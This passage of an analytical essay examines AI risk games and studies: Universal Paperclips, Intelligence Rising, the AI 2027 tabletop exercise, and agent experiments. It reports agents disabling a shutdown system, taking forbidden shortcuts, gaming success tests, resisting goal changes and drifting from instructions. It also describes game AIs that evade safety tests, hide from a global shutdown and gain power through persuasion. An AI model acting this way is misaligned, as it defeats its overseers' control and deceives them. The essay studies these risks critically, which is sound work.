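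So far the argument still ends in the paperclip apocalypse, but Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. Such a specialist would have a goal other than making paperclips and would be stronger than the AI that switched it on. It would take everyone's resources, including that AI's, and leave it with no paperclips. Because the paperclip AI predicts this, it never switches the specialist on. It may still switch on research AIs, which have no power to seize anything, and it gets its materials through voluntary trade.

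Gans acknowledges that his conclusion depends on the assumption that an AI can't improve itself directly. If a single system can grow more powerful while keeping its original goal, the danger returns. It may also return if an AI is better than humans at writing goals for the AIs it creates. Gans thinks researchers should study both possibilities, and he does not mean his result as a reason for complacency.

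*Universal Paperclips* contains both possibilities. On Earth the AI adds processors and memory to itself and its goal never changes, so it has no reason for the restraint Gans describes. In space it has to rely on offspring, and some of them turn against it. The player still launches the probes because drift removes only some of them and the rest can win the war. In Gans's model, by contrast, the offspring takes everything. Whether restraint is worthwhile thus depends on how much a creator expects to lose, and neither the model nor the game gives an independent reason to prefer one estimate of that loss over another. Software can also be copied exactly, and an AI that could make perfect copies of itself would share their goal and so, by Gans's definition, have no control problem.

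### What is missing

The game has one AI and no other developers. The only rival is a paperclip company, which the player buys. No competitor pressures the supervisors to hurry, so the game doesn't show why a careful team might release an AI it did not trust. Bostrom warned that his argument for unlimited expansion is more complicated when an AI may face others of similar power.

The game also leaves out misuse, since nobody in it tries to use the AI to do harm. In the original paper, just before the paperclip example, Bostrom describes developers who deliberately build a superintelligence to serve a small group instead of humanity in general.

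Humans in Universal Paperclips barely defend themselves. Yudkowsky would call that realistic, at least against a superintelligence. But at the start the AI can't afford a spool of wire, and people have hours of play in which they might inspect it, limit it or turn it off. Players learn nothing about which of those measures might work.

The game begins with a button marked "Make Paperclip", so it leaves out how the AI came to have its goal. For anyone who wants to prevent such an outcome, this is the most important omission. Bostrom blamed programmers who specified the wrong goal. Yudkowsky gave Wired a different account, in which the AI's makers lose control of its goal as it improves. What best satisfies the new goal happens to be tiny molecular shapes that look like paperclips, without anyone having asked for paperclips. A clearer instruction might prevent the mistake in Bostrom's account,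 but it wouldn't help in Yudkowsky's.

### How far today's AI agents resemble a paperclip maximiser

In 2003 Bostrom imagined an AI with an explicit, clearly identified top goal, and thought this was a good way to build one. The leading systems are instead language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of data and are then trained further to follow instructions and complete tasks. As agents, they also run programs and use tools. The finished system gets its immediate goal from instructions in ordinary language and its general tendencies from training, rather than from a number it was programmed to maximise.

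Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested whether such agents seek power anyway. In *SysAdmin*, they made seven leading models administrators of a simulated computer system and gave them 2,800 tasks in all. They looked for actions the tasks did not require, such as an agent giving itself permanent access to the machine. After they corrected for errors by the AI judges, the models' rates of power-seeking ranged from zero to about 5%. Two other problems were more pronounced. Agents gamed the tests that measured their success, and they resisted changes to their goals. The researchers count that resistance separately from power-seeking, but it is close to one of the five tendencies on Bostrom's list.

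*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varied the circumstances more systematically, testing ten models on seven office-like tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, which most versions forbade. In one task, an agent had to save a training run before a cost-control system shut it down, and could cheat by disabling the shutdown. In another, it could take money from a different team's budget. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the 86. Telling the agents that success was critical made little difference. Blocking the official procedure, so that only the forbidden shortcut would work, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points.

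That last result, in which some agents break a rule when the goal requires it, is what one would expect from instrumental convergence. But these agents are far from being maximisers, which would take any helpful shortcut they could get away with. Low rates of rule-breaking are still less reassuring than they look, because Bostrom's patient AI would also behave well while it was weak. His argument is hard to test because both good and bad behaviour fit it.

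Another line of research asks whether models are consistent enough to pursue any goal for long. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same questions to models many times over, usually at least 30, and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the tendency to go wrong in the same way each time, as a paperclip maximiser would, while variance is error that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence". In models from mid-2025, incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or slightly less consistent on the hardest ones. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

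*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper measures incoherence as a ratio. A model that almost never errs could score as highly incoherent if its few errors were scattered, yet still pursue a goal with great success. A rock would be perfectly coherent by the same measure. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence.

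The study is also of limited relevance to paperclips for another reason, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. Their tasks had correct answers, so they could count any departure from the answer as an error. An AI that faithfully maximises paperclips because somebody told it to makes no errors of this kind. The fault, as in Bostrom's example, is in the instruction its programmers gave it. The team worries that where developers specify a goal badly, this kind of fault will come to dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink.

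Language-model agents also have their own form of value drift. The *Technical Report* (2025) on the subject found that every agent tested strayed from its original instructions to some degree over long tasks with competing goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes newer agents that were told to maximise profit for a fictional hedge fund and held to that goal well under pressure. But when researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift. Unlike the probes in the game, these agents drifted because of the text they were given, without any change to the underlying model. The same work warns that steadier agents would also be dangerous, because agents' inability to stick to a goal for long currently helps limit their deception.

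## Intelligence Rising: a role-play of the race between states and companies

Intelligence Rising puts small teams in charge of two governments and two technology companies that are all trying to build advanced AI. A game takes about four hours, covers roughly a decade, and usually ends when someone builds radically transformative AI. This is the designers' term for the game's most advanced level of AI, which has effects comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most of the difficulty comes from rival developers, which the player of *Universal Paperclips* doesn't face.

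Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the game two purposes: exploring plausible AI futures and raising awareness of catastrophic risks. CSER puts the second more bluntly, saying it wants radically transformative AI and its dangers to "feel more plausible" to policy staff and students. The two purposes can conflict, because designers who want players to leave worried about an AI race have a reason to write rules under which racing goes badly. Knowing the rules in some detail therefore helps in interpreting the results.

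### From free-form role-play to fixed rules

The game stayed free-form for two years after its first trial in 2017. Avin developed it with James Fox, a computer scientist at Oxford, and Ross Gruetzemacher, who now teaches business analytics at Wichita State University. By early 2020 they had run more than 30 events, for groups of 3 to 70 people.

Players chose their own roles, which ranged from presidents and generals to robotics companies, campaign groups and the United Nations. They could attempt whatever they liked, such as breaking up a technology company, luring researchers abroad or interfering with the supply of AI chips. Avin and colleagues asked them to be realistic without being too cautious, and suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player gives only a 10% chance of happening. This seems sensible, because real leaders sometimes do surprising things, and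 a game in which everyone always made the most likely move would be more predictable than real life.

In September 2019 the designers and several collaborators spent five days at the Future of Humanity Institute writing a structured version. Its eight characters were two leaders each from the American and Chinese governments, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet, which owns Google, and the Chinese company Tencent. Research now followed a fixed chart. A score named "world chaos" tracked global instability, including the possibility that excitement about AI would distract governments from inequality or climate change.

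The designers revised the game again in February 2020 and moved it online that spring because of the pandemic. The online version ran mainly on Google Slides and the chat service Discord. It added formal ways to win and lose, and a simpler research chart. All 43 games in the later study used essentially this version, including the in-person games held from 2022 onward, which players followed on laptops and phones.

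The facilitators noticed that players in the same room paid more attention and came up with more creative actions, often because they were arguing with their teammates. Online players were more likely to be reading their email. Online, facilitators also struggled to keep track of the story across parallel video calls and private messages. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say these differences did not directly affect the stories that emerged. That would be a little surprising, given that online players were less creative, and the team did not analyse in-person and online games separately.

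### The rules

Four teams, usually of two or three people, play the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. Each has a score for hard power (military force), soft power (influence over opinion, laws and events), cyber power (hacking and defending against it) and budget. Each also has some AI "talent", meaning researchers. The players' introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, promise four to six rounds of about half an hour. A round represents two years and goes as follows:

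1. The teams negotiate with one another and settle on a strategy.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions. It can try anything from a new law to an invasion, but at least one of the two must be public.
3. Each team assigns all of its talent to research or to developing products and capabilities. It can keep this secret from the others.
4. The facilitator resolves everybody's choices together, reports the results of secret actions privately, and announces the new state of the world.

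Teams commit to their choices before seeing what the others have chosen. The limit of two policy actions is meant to make attention scarce. A government that uses one action on a riot and the other on a trade dispute cannot regulate AI until two years later.

Research follows a "technology tree", a chart showing which technologies a team must develop before it can work on others. The online version has one lane for AI that uses language and models the world, and another for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the first level of the language lane, a team can research a general language model, which earns it one extra talent. It can then develop a text-completion product worth one point of budget, or automated propaganda worth one point of soft power. Because talent used for research can bring in more talent, a team that gets ahead early tends to stay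 ahead. Some applications also set off "concerns", harmful side effects that the designers wrote in advance. Players can use their actions to reduce these.

The fourth and last level offers two kinds of radically transformative AI. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means an agent that pursues goals. The other is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), an idea from the researcher Eric Drexler, in which many specialised AI services together do what a general system could do, with no single agent in charge.

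The facilitator resolves actions by rolling six-sided dice, and a 5 or a 6 is a success. In the 2020 version, each talent on a research project gave it one die. If a single success is enough, a project with *n* dice succeeds with probability

1 − (2/3)^*n*,

which is 33% for one die, 56% for two, 70% for three and 80% for four. A team with four talents that puts all of them on one technology will usually get it. Splitting them into two pairs would bring in more technologies on average (1.1 instead of 0.8), but the team could be much less sure of getting the one it wanted.

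A team wins by leading the next-highest team by three points in one of its four scores and keeping that lead for a full turn, or by safely developing AGI or CAIS. Everybody loses if global stability falls to zero, or if somebody develops AGI or CAIS without enough safety work. The facilitator makes a final roll to determine whether a finished system is safe. Earlier safety research improves the odds, but facilitators had no uniform way of setting them, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues list among the differences between games.

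### One turn, worked through

The following turn is invented and set in 2029. The assumed rule is that a team gets one die for each talent on a project and one for each point of power or budget it commits to an action.

| Team | Public action | Other action | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Found a joint safety institute with China (3 soft power) | Public: retrain workers who lost jobs to AI (2 budget) | 1 talent on safety |
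| China | Join the institute (1 soft power) | Secret: break into Alphabet's servers (4 cyber power) | 1 talent on a language product |
| Alphabet | Advertise its commitment to safety (2 soft power) | Secret: hire away Tencent's researchers (2 budget) | 4 talents on a third-level technology |
| Tencent | Launch a cheap assistant abroad (2 budget) | Public: lobby Beijing for chips (1 soft power) | 2 talents on the same technology |

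The facilitator rolls three dice for the institute and gets a 6, so it opens. China's break-in has an 80% chance of success, and it succeeds. Alphabet has the same chance of reaching its new technology, but rolls 1, 2, 4 and 4 and fails. Tencent fails too.

The facilitator then tells the Chinese team privately that it has copied Alphabet's unfinished work, and gives it two extra dice for the next round. The theft also raises China's cyber score from 6 to 7, while the American score is still 4. If nobody narrows that gap during that round, China wins without building radically transformative AI.

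The public hears about a new institute and a company that cares about safety. The Americans are pleased. The Chinese team knows from the stolen files that Alphabet assigned nobody to safety, but it can't say so without admitting the theft.

The facilitator decides what a success means, so the game is less mechanical than the dice make it look. The rules don't specify that stolen research is worth two dice. Another facilitator might have let China skip a level, or let Alphabet discover the break-in and cause a diplomatic crisis.

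### Who played the 43 games, and who remembered them

The main evidence about what players do comes from a study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, released as a preprint in October 2024 and published in the journal *Futures* in February 2025. It covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

Five of the games, with 20 to 60 players each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to know and care about AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups, usually of 8 to 12 people. Think tanks and other non-profits arranged seven of these, university courses seven, AI companies four and insurance companies two. Most of the rest were for students, trainees and academics. In at least 10 games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in 15 more, most were training to do so. No more than four games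 lacked players with relevant expertise.

The study treats this expertise as a source of realism, which is fair up to a point, but the players came mostly by word of mouth from circles already interested in AI risk. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, one in Singapore and none in China, while eight were entirely online. So mostly Western players decided what China's president would do, and facilitators from British and American universities decided whether it worked. Even for Western roles, Avin and colleagues had found that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about but little idea of what the head of an AI lab does.

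The study draws on the memories of three people, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, who ran 20, 19 and 15 of the games, some of them together. Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, recording the story and ranking eleven themes such as espionage, military threats and agreements, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games. About a quarter of the games also had a report to the client.

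A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, organised the reflections. He gave each facilitator a summary of the forms from their own games. The three then separately answered three questions: what policymakers need to hear about AI in the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the games had changed their own views. In a joint session, they grouped these answers on a virtual whiteboard and discussed them. The results include twelve recurring patterns, with examples of the actions behind them.

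This is better than three people simply writing down what they remember, but the main problem remains that the facilitators designed the game, ruled on its outcomes, swapped experiences throughout and then wrote the paper. They acknowledge this, and also that they were "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". Saeri's procedure reduced the influence the three had on one another at the final stage, but it couldn't recover what had happened in the 26 games without forms, and nobody outside the team coded recordings or transcripts. The patterns are best read as what experienced referees remember, described with "most" and "often" instead of rates.

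The question about what policymakers need to hear also invites answers that don't come from the games. One of the five main messages is that a few companies and states hold most of the power over how AI develops. To support this, the paper discusses competition for researchers, the market for Nvidia's chips and the capital that start-ups need. The message may well be right, but a game with two companies and two governments could hardly have shown otherwise. The authors argue instead that because power is so concentrated in reality, a game with very few parties can still produce a fairly plausible story. They accept that a full-scale wargame with many more parties would probably be worth running.

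### What players kept doing

A race usually develops between the companies. They stress safety when they talk to governments but often neglect it in their own research. This seems striking at first because the players work on AI risk professionally. Perhaps the pressures of a race are strong enough to override their good intentions.

But the study can't rule out another explanation. The slides tell players to embody their assigned character, so someone who already believes that AI companies make insincere promises about safety will play an insincere company. The game would then show what people in the field think of AI companies. Interviews straight after play could help to separate the two explanations, if players said whether they cut corners because they felt they had to or because they thought the real company would.

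Teams also spy on each other, mostly in secret, and steal research, so a lead depends on cybersecurity as well as talent. The rules encourage this because each team has two policy actions each round and has to make only one of them public. Players who can't think of another use for the secret action eventually think of hacking.

National blocs are common, with Alphabet siding with Washington and Tencent with Beijing. Sometimes a government tries to nationalise its company. These blocs are hard to interpret, because having one company per country makes the alliance an obvious choice. In the earlier structured games, Avin and colleagues saw other coalitions hold, including some between the two governments and between the heads of rival labs.

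In the game, governments usually fall behind. They respond to harms after the event with policies that are rarely inventive, and by the time a policy takes effect the companies have moved on. The designers acknowledge that they built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems for states unless the states acted early. The finding is therefore that players mostly failed to act early, even though many of them knew the subject well, which is a narrower claim than "governments can't keep up with AI".

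Losing teams sometimes attack the leading team. A government that expects a rival to deploy radically transformative AI may use military force to prevent it, and the designers told Axios that they have grown more worried about this over the years. Players have an incentive to gamble on war that real leaders lack, because a team that is sure to lose has nothing to give up when the game is about to end, and nobody has to govern the country afterwards.

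Teams reach international agreements in many games, but late agreements tend to fail. By then the teams have reasons to distrust each other, and one is usually close enough to winning to be tempted to keep racing. Games end better when teams coordinate early or agree to pause development while they work on safety. In 2020, Avin and colleagues reported similar findings from a small number of games. Cooperation on safety was often necessary for a good ending, and it was easier to achieve if it began early or if everyone recognised a common threat, such as after a major accident.

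In one online game, an agreement started early but still failed. The American team spent about six years of game time persuading the others to stop nearly all research on new AI capabilities and concentrate on safety. Companies that nobody was playing continued their research anyway. China, whose player had played before, had been secretly building up cyber power since the first round. In the rush to sign one version of the treaty, China's player left out a promise not to hack, and the American player didn't notice.

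When China came close to winning through cyber power, the Americans agreed to ignore Alphabet's breaking the treaty to research cyber weapons. Alphabet openly pursued AGI instead. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, the United States replied with nuclear weapons, and China won anyway because its cyber forces were too widely distributed to destroy.

An American player had about two minutes to respond to Alphabet's move and couldn't think of anything in time. The player later thought that the rules might have allowed an invasion of Alphabet. The player also admitted to wavering throughout the game between acting as a real administration would and acting as an altruist in the White House. The move had surprised the facilitator, who thought afterwards that he should perhaps have used dice to decide whether Alphabet could keep its research secret.

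The 43-game study reports that the facilitators never saw a team delay deploying radically transformative AI because of worries about safety. That may be slightly too strong, since in the game just described, China spent years validating its safety procedures before fully deploying CAIS, which turned out to be safe. But by then China had no serious rival left, so it could wait. If anything, this supports the view that competition makes teams hurry.

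### What the safety roll does to the ending

Each team that deploys radically transformative AI makes its own safety roll, and one unsafe system is enough to spoil the ending for everybody. The effect on the odds is large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each system has an 80% chance of being safe:

| Systems deployed | Chance that all are safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 51% |
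| 4 | 41% |

If three teams each build a system with an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all three are safe is 0.8³, or 51.2%. To raise that to 80%, each system would need about a 93% chance of being safe. Some of the benefit of coordination in these games therefore comes from building fewer systems. If the teams agree to build just one, the ending is likely to be better even if they do no extra safety work.

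The arithmetic rests on two assumptions. The first is that the systems succeed or fail independently. If all three teams relied on the same safety method, and it worked either for everyone or for no one, the chance of a good ending would still be 80%. Competing labs hire from the same pool of researchers and read many of the same papers, so their failures would probably be somewhat correlated. The second assumption is that safe systems can't contain an unsafe one. Many people who worry about AI would accept that for a superintelligence, but the claim is contested, and players who lose to a single bad roll may not realise that the rule reflects an opinion.

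How the slides define winning also matters. Suppose two companies are competing and the first deployment ends the game. Company A could deploy now, with a 60% chance that its system is safe. If it waits a round, that chance rises to 80%, but company B has a 70% chance of deploying first, with a system that has only a 60% chance of being safe.

| A's choice | A wins | Somebody deploys a safe system |
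|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 60% | 60% |
| Wait alone | 24% | 66% |
| Both wait until 80% safe, then either is equally likely to deploy first | 40% | 80% |

A player who only wants to win should deploy now, whatever B promises, while one who mainly wants to avoid a catastrophe should try hard for an agreement and prefer waiting alone to deploying now. According to the slides, one team can win and everyone can lose, but there is no listed way for all four teams to win together. Under those rules, people who have come to play a game would probably race a lot, whatever they believe about AI. Real executives and presidents also care about winning, but they care about staying alive too. The American player in the game described above realised too late that a Chinese victory was better than everybody losing.

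The designers also chose the pace of technology. Players reach radically transformative AI within roughly a decade because a game has to finish in an afternoon, and slow progress would give them little to decide. Avin and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that this assumed fairly rapid progress, on which experts disagreed, and said they pointed this out in every debrief. They defended the choice partly by arguing that if transformative change might come within decades, decision-makers need to prepare for it. The assumption seems more plausible in 2026 than it did then, but it still affects the results, because two-year rounds give a government only a handful of chances to act.

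The same goes for an early finding that players in almost all games kept pursuing more advanced technology with all the resources they could spare, even after earlier advances had proved dangerous. The later slides require each team to assign all its talent every round. Teams can assign that talent to safety but can't leave it idle, so they have to be inventive to bring about a general pause.

The patterns still have some value, because players could have signed treaties early, run companies honestly and governed patiently. The facilitators say that some did and that their games ended better. But the study can't show how much of the racing came from the players and how much from the rules, because nearly all the games used the same rules. How well the patterns match what real companies and governments have done is a separate question.

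### Later versions

The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has looked after the game since 2022. CSER lists five versions, including an educational board game and free-form role-plays for large groups and for senior decision-makers, so the original format is still used alongside the structured one. The designers also survey players before and after games, which could eventually show whether playing changes players' beliefs.

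By March 2025, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, the company teams could play as OpenAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and large groups could add another company, such as Google. Gruetzemacher said that games now took four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated version, and that attempts to make the game much shorter had failed. He also said that the race was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. He would like to run the game for members of the Trump administration, and hoped it would help them see a need, as a matter of national security, for some coordination on how companies develop AI.

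The charity has since moved into AI in scientific research. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* describes a session with Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency on Science 2030, a role-play about the next five years of that field. A 2026 documentary is also titled *Intelligence Rising*, but the British Council (2026) credits its wargame to the technology founder Marc Warner, so the wargame may well be a different one.

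The most useful change for research came in 2023, when the designers introduced a "Policy Tree" based on new scholarship about how to govern the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the games that used it out of their study to keep the rest comparable. That was reasonable, but those games may be their best chance to test whether the results come from the players or the rules. If governments given worked-out policies act earlier and more inventively, then governments in the 43 games were slow and reactive largely because the earlier rules left players to invent policies themselves in half an hour. If governments still lag behind the companies, the pattern would be more convincing.

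## The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise: playing through the arrival of superintelligence

A game of Intelligence Rising usually ends when somebody builds the most advanced AI. The AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit that forecasts the future of AI, runs an exercise that starts some months before that point and continues through it, with one participant playing the AI.

The same team wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming and then AI research, after which progress becomes extremely fast. In the "race" ending, a misaligned AI takes over and humanity dies out. In the "slowdown" ending, the company reins in its AI, and a handful of people end up with enormous power. The scenario and the exercise aren't fully independent evidence,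 because the team drew on about 25 runs of the exercise to write the scenario, and the exercise takes its opening situation from the scenario.

### How the exercise runs

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people. It opens in the scenario's version of April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human. China has stolen the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and can run its own copy. Both sides are using AI to speed up their research.

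The organisers chose to start the exercise in April 2027 because they consider it the last period in the scenario that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". They think major governments are unlikely to intervene before someone automates the work of research engineers, and that no company is likely to become secure enough to keep China out. After that, governments will consider extreme moves. Starting then fits many of the hardest decisions into the four hours but leaves out earlier ones. Nobody can play a government that forced the company to improve its security in 2026, so the exercise can't show whether that would have helped.

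Players play the US president and advisers, the leading AI company, China, the AI safety community and the AI. Some sessions add Europe, or the press and public. In a later version announced by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, a facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions, rolling dice only when the result is uncertain. That version starts in January 2028, with an AI that can do a remote employee's job. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months, whereas a turn of similar length in Intelligence Rising covers two years. There is time for at most eight turns in four hours.

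The team has run the exercise more than 30 times. Participants have included congressional staffers, journalists, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A listing by SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, gives the number of players as over 200, while the organisers say hundreds. Both are plausible, since even 25 games of 8 to 14 people would have 200 to 350 places.

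According to the organisers, most games end with superintelligence. Governments are sometimes "asleep at the wheel" and let the leading company take power. The AI sometimes does what people intended and sometimes doesn't. There are always cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games reach a third world war. Armstrong's method of forecasting from role-plays would require knowing what share of games had each outcome, and "sometimes" is too vague for that. Some of the patterns are also unsurprising. For example, a game that begins just after a huge cyber theft is likely to include more hacking.

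The rules' contribution is harder to work out here than in Intelligence Rising. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the organisers looked for people to build an internet version that they hoped millions would eventually play. One interested reader asked for a write-up of the exercise because they had found "precious little mechanical information" in the published summary.

### An afternoon as the AI

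In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025), Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, describes playing the AI. He sat at a conference table with about a dozen people. The players acting as the president and his chief of staff sat opposite him, and the man on his left represented the entire AI safety community. A facilitator from the *AI 2027* team ran the game. Players could choose their actions, but AI abilities grew at the speed forecast in the *AI 2027* scenario, so Adler's character became more capable every round, including at training its own successors.

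Adler first had to roll dice to determine the AI's goals. The AI Futures Project believes that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended, so the first very powerful ones might or might not share human values. The roll went badly for the humans. Adler's AI wasn't evil, but if forced to choose, it would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

This is a more interesting way to represent misalignment than the safety roll at the end of Intelligence Rising. The AI's goals are settled early, and a person then acts on them while the others look for signs of trouble. But the designers still decide how likely a bad roll is. The chance that a game ends in an AI takeover is roughly

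*p* × *q*,

where *p* is the chance that the dice produce a misaligned AI and *q* is the chance that such an AI then wins. Only *q* depends on what the players do. If *q* is 50%, a designer who sets *p* at 60% will see takeovers in 30% of games, and one who sets it at 10% will see them in 5%. A count of takeovers therefore says little about the danger unless one already accepts the designer's *p*.

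*q* also has a problem. Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's would be, which makes the AI in the game too weak. The other players and the facilitator can correct for this by assuming that the AI would find a way to succeed, but then their assumption determines the outcome.

Something similar happened in a game in Washington, which a player describes in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*. The participants included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials. The AI went rogue so openly that every country agreed to shut AI down. Unplugging all the servers took the players a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that they had lost, because the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everybody, perhaps by a method none of them could think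 of.

The players' verdict may have been right, but they never played that part. When they turned off every AI, they also lost any that might have helped them against the one that escaped. This less obvious drawback matters to people planning an emergency shutdown, whether or not they agree with the verdict.

### Two attempts at a pause

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, played in two variants of the exercise. In the first, the US administration was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it regarded both existential risk and American dominance of AI as unacceptable. The other human players acted as they thought the real parties would, and the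 AIs won easily.

Kwa attributes the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. If talks failed, it could expect to win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. China therefore had good reason to accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal in the first game, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second game, China was the one asking for a pause, and it had nothing to offer a leading country that didn't care about the risk.

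To illustrate the asymmetry with invented numbers, suppose that a race carries a 30% risk of an AI takeover and a pause reduces this to 5%. If humans stay in control after a race, the United States would get 90% of the benefits of AI and China 10%. A government that takes the risk seriously uses these risk estimates, while one that dismisses it assumes no risk in either case. The table shows which shares for China the two governments would accept in return for a pause.

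| Who takes the risk seriously | Least that China accepts | Most that the US gives |
|---|---|---|
| Only the United States | 10% | 34% |
| Only China | 7% | 10% |
| Both | 7% | 34% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% |

A worried United States values the race at 0.7 × 90 = 63, so it prefers a pause as long as 95% of its share is worth more than that. It can concede a large part of its share because it has so much to lose. A worried China lowers its demand by less than three points. The small range that remains in the second row would disappear if pausing had any downside for the Americans, or if China refused to tolerate American dominance, as it did in Kwa's game, and so insisted on more than 10%.

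On this reasoning, a pause depends mainly on whether the leader is worried. The argument seems sound given its assumptions, and one can check it without playing the game. But somebody thought of it because of the game, much as in Schelling's story about the kerosene in Tehran.

The comparison is much weaker as a test of the two policies. It consists of one game of each kind. The AI's goals were drawn at random from a range that included good, bad and mixed goals, so the AI players in different games may have wanted very different things. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought China could have been bolder, especially in seeking a deal early, and wanted to try the variant again. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China little time. A fairer comparison would repeat both variants several times with the same goals for the AI, and start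 some games a year or two earlier.

The American-led pause also assumes an unlikely government. The team has since developed the idea into a full proposal, Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo by 80,000 Hours (2026), reports that Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. One easy victory in the exercise is consistent with that estimate or a much higher one.

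Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A avoids the bargaining problem. Plan A offers China access to algorithms, time to catch up, and eventually a place near the front, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. In the table's terms, Friedman doubts that a real US government would be in the first row. A game can't settle that doubt if its rules require the American player to be worried and competent.

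### How the AIs won

The AI in "Optimal China" sought power but kept to some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed its power-seeking because they mostly looked for outrageous behaviour, which this AI would have avoided. It gained influence largely by advising people. Once AI advisers were good enough, everyone who mattered strategically had to have one, and the AIs could use any conflict between humans to advance their own aims. Kwa also thought that an AI that faithfully follows its written guidelines can still become dangerous if the people it advises gradually rewrite those guidelines to suit it.

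Kwa isn't sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in these games. That doubt matters because persuasion is hard to adjudicate. Dice can decide whether an attack on a data centre succeeds, but whether a president would take an AI's advice against the national interest depends on the president. In the game, another player makes that decision, often knowing that the AI may be untrustworthy.

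Some discoveries needed less guesswork. At one point, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed data centres and with them much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, even more important. If a month of Taiwanese production normally adds 3% to the world's stock, for example, it adds 10% after an attack that destroys 70% of the stock. The chip factories therefore become more valuable to control while the countries involved are already exchanging fire.

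One reader of Kwa's account questioned the small number of AI factions. Today, copies of the same model pursue whatever goals their users give them, so the reader expected thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with separate goals. An organiser replied that the game had included many minor AIs, but computing power was very unequally divided. The leading company's own AIs made up 20% of the AI population at first and a little over half at one stage, and the five largest factions controlled about 90% of the computing power and money. The simplification is reasonable if that concentration is realistic, but otherwise the games probably make it too easy for one AI to win.

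### The case for playing it out

Kokotajlo and colleagues list wargames among the sources for *AI 2027*, along with trend extrapolation, experience at OpenAI, and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular conclusion. They wrote the race ending first, then added a second because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

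The AI Futures Project calls predicting the arrival of superintelligence an impossible task, like predicting a third world war but with less precedent. The group still thinks it is worth attempting, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to game out a war over Taiwan. Working through a complete story makes people notice connections they had missed, and a concrete prediction lets others check years later who was right. As evidence, the group cites a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It got many things wrong, but it anticipated American restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

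That is an impressive record for one forecaster, though it is stronger evidence for the value of writing scenarios than of playing games. The Taiwan comparison also only partly holds. A military planner knows the width of the strait and roughly how many missiles each side has, whereas the facilitator of the AI exercise has to make up the most important variable, which is what a superintelligence can do.

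The AI Futures Project makes a better argument in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 that presents Plan A and also draws on tabletop exercises. It claims that most AI policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. Advocates rarely try this with their own ideas because the results might embarrass them. A game can test a plan in the same way, with the advantage that the opponents are real people who want it to fail. One game can be enough to find a flaw, which remains a flaw even if the game was unrealistic in other ways.

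### A move nobody made

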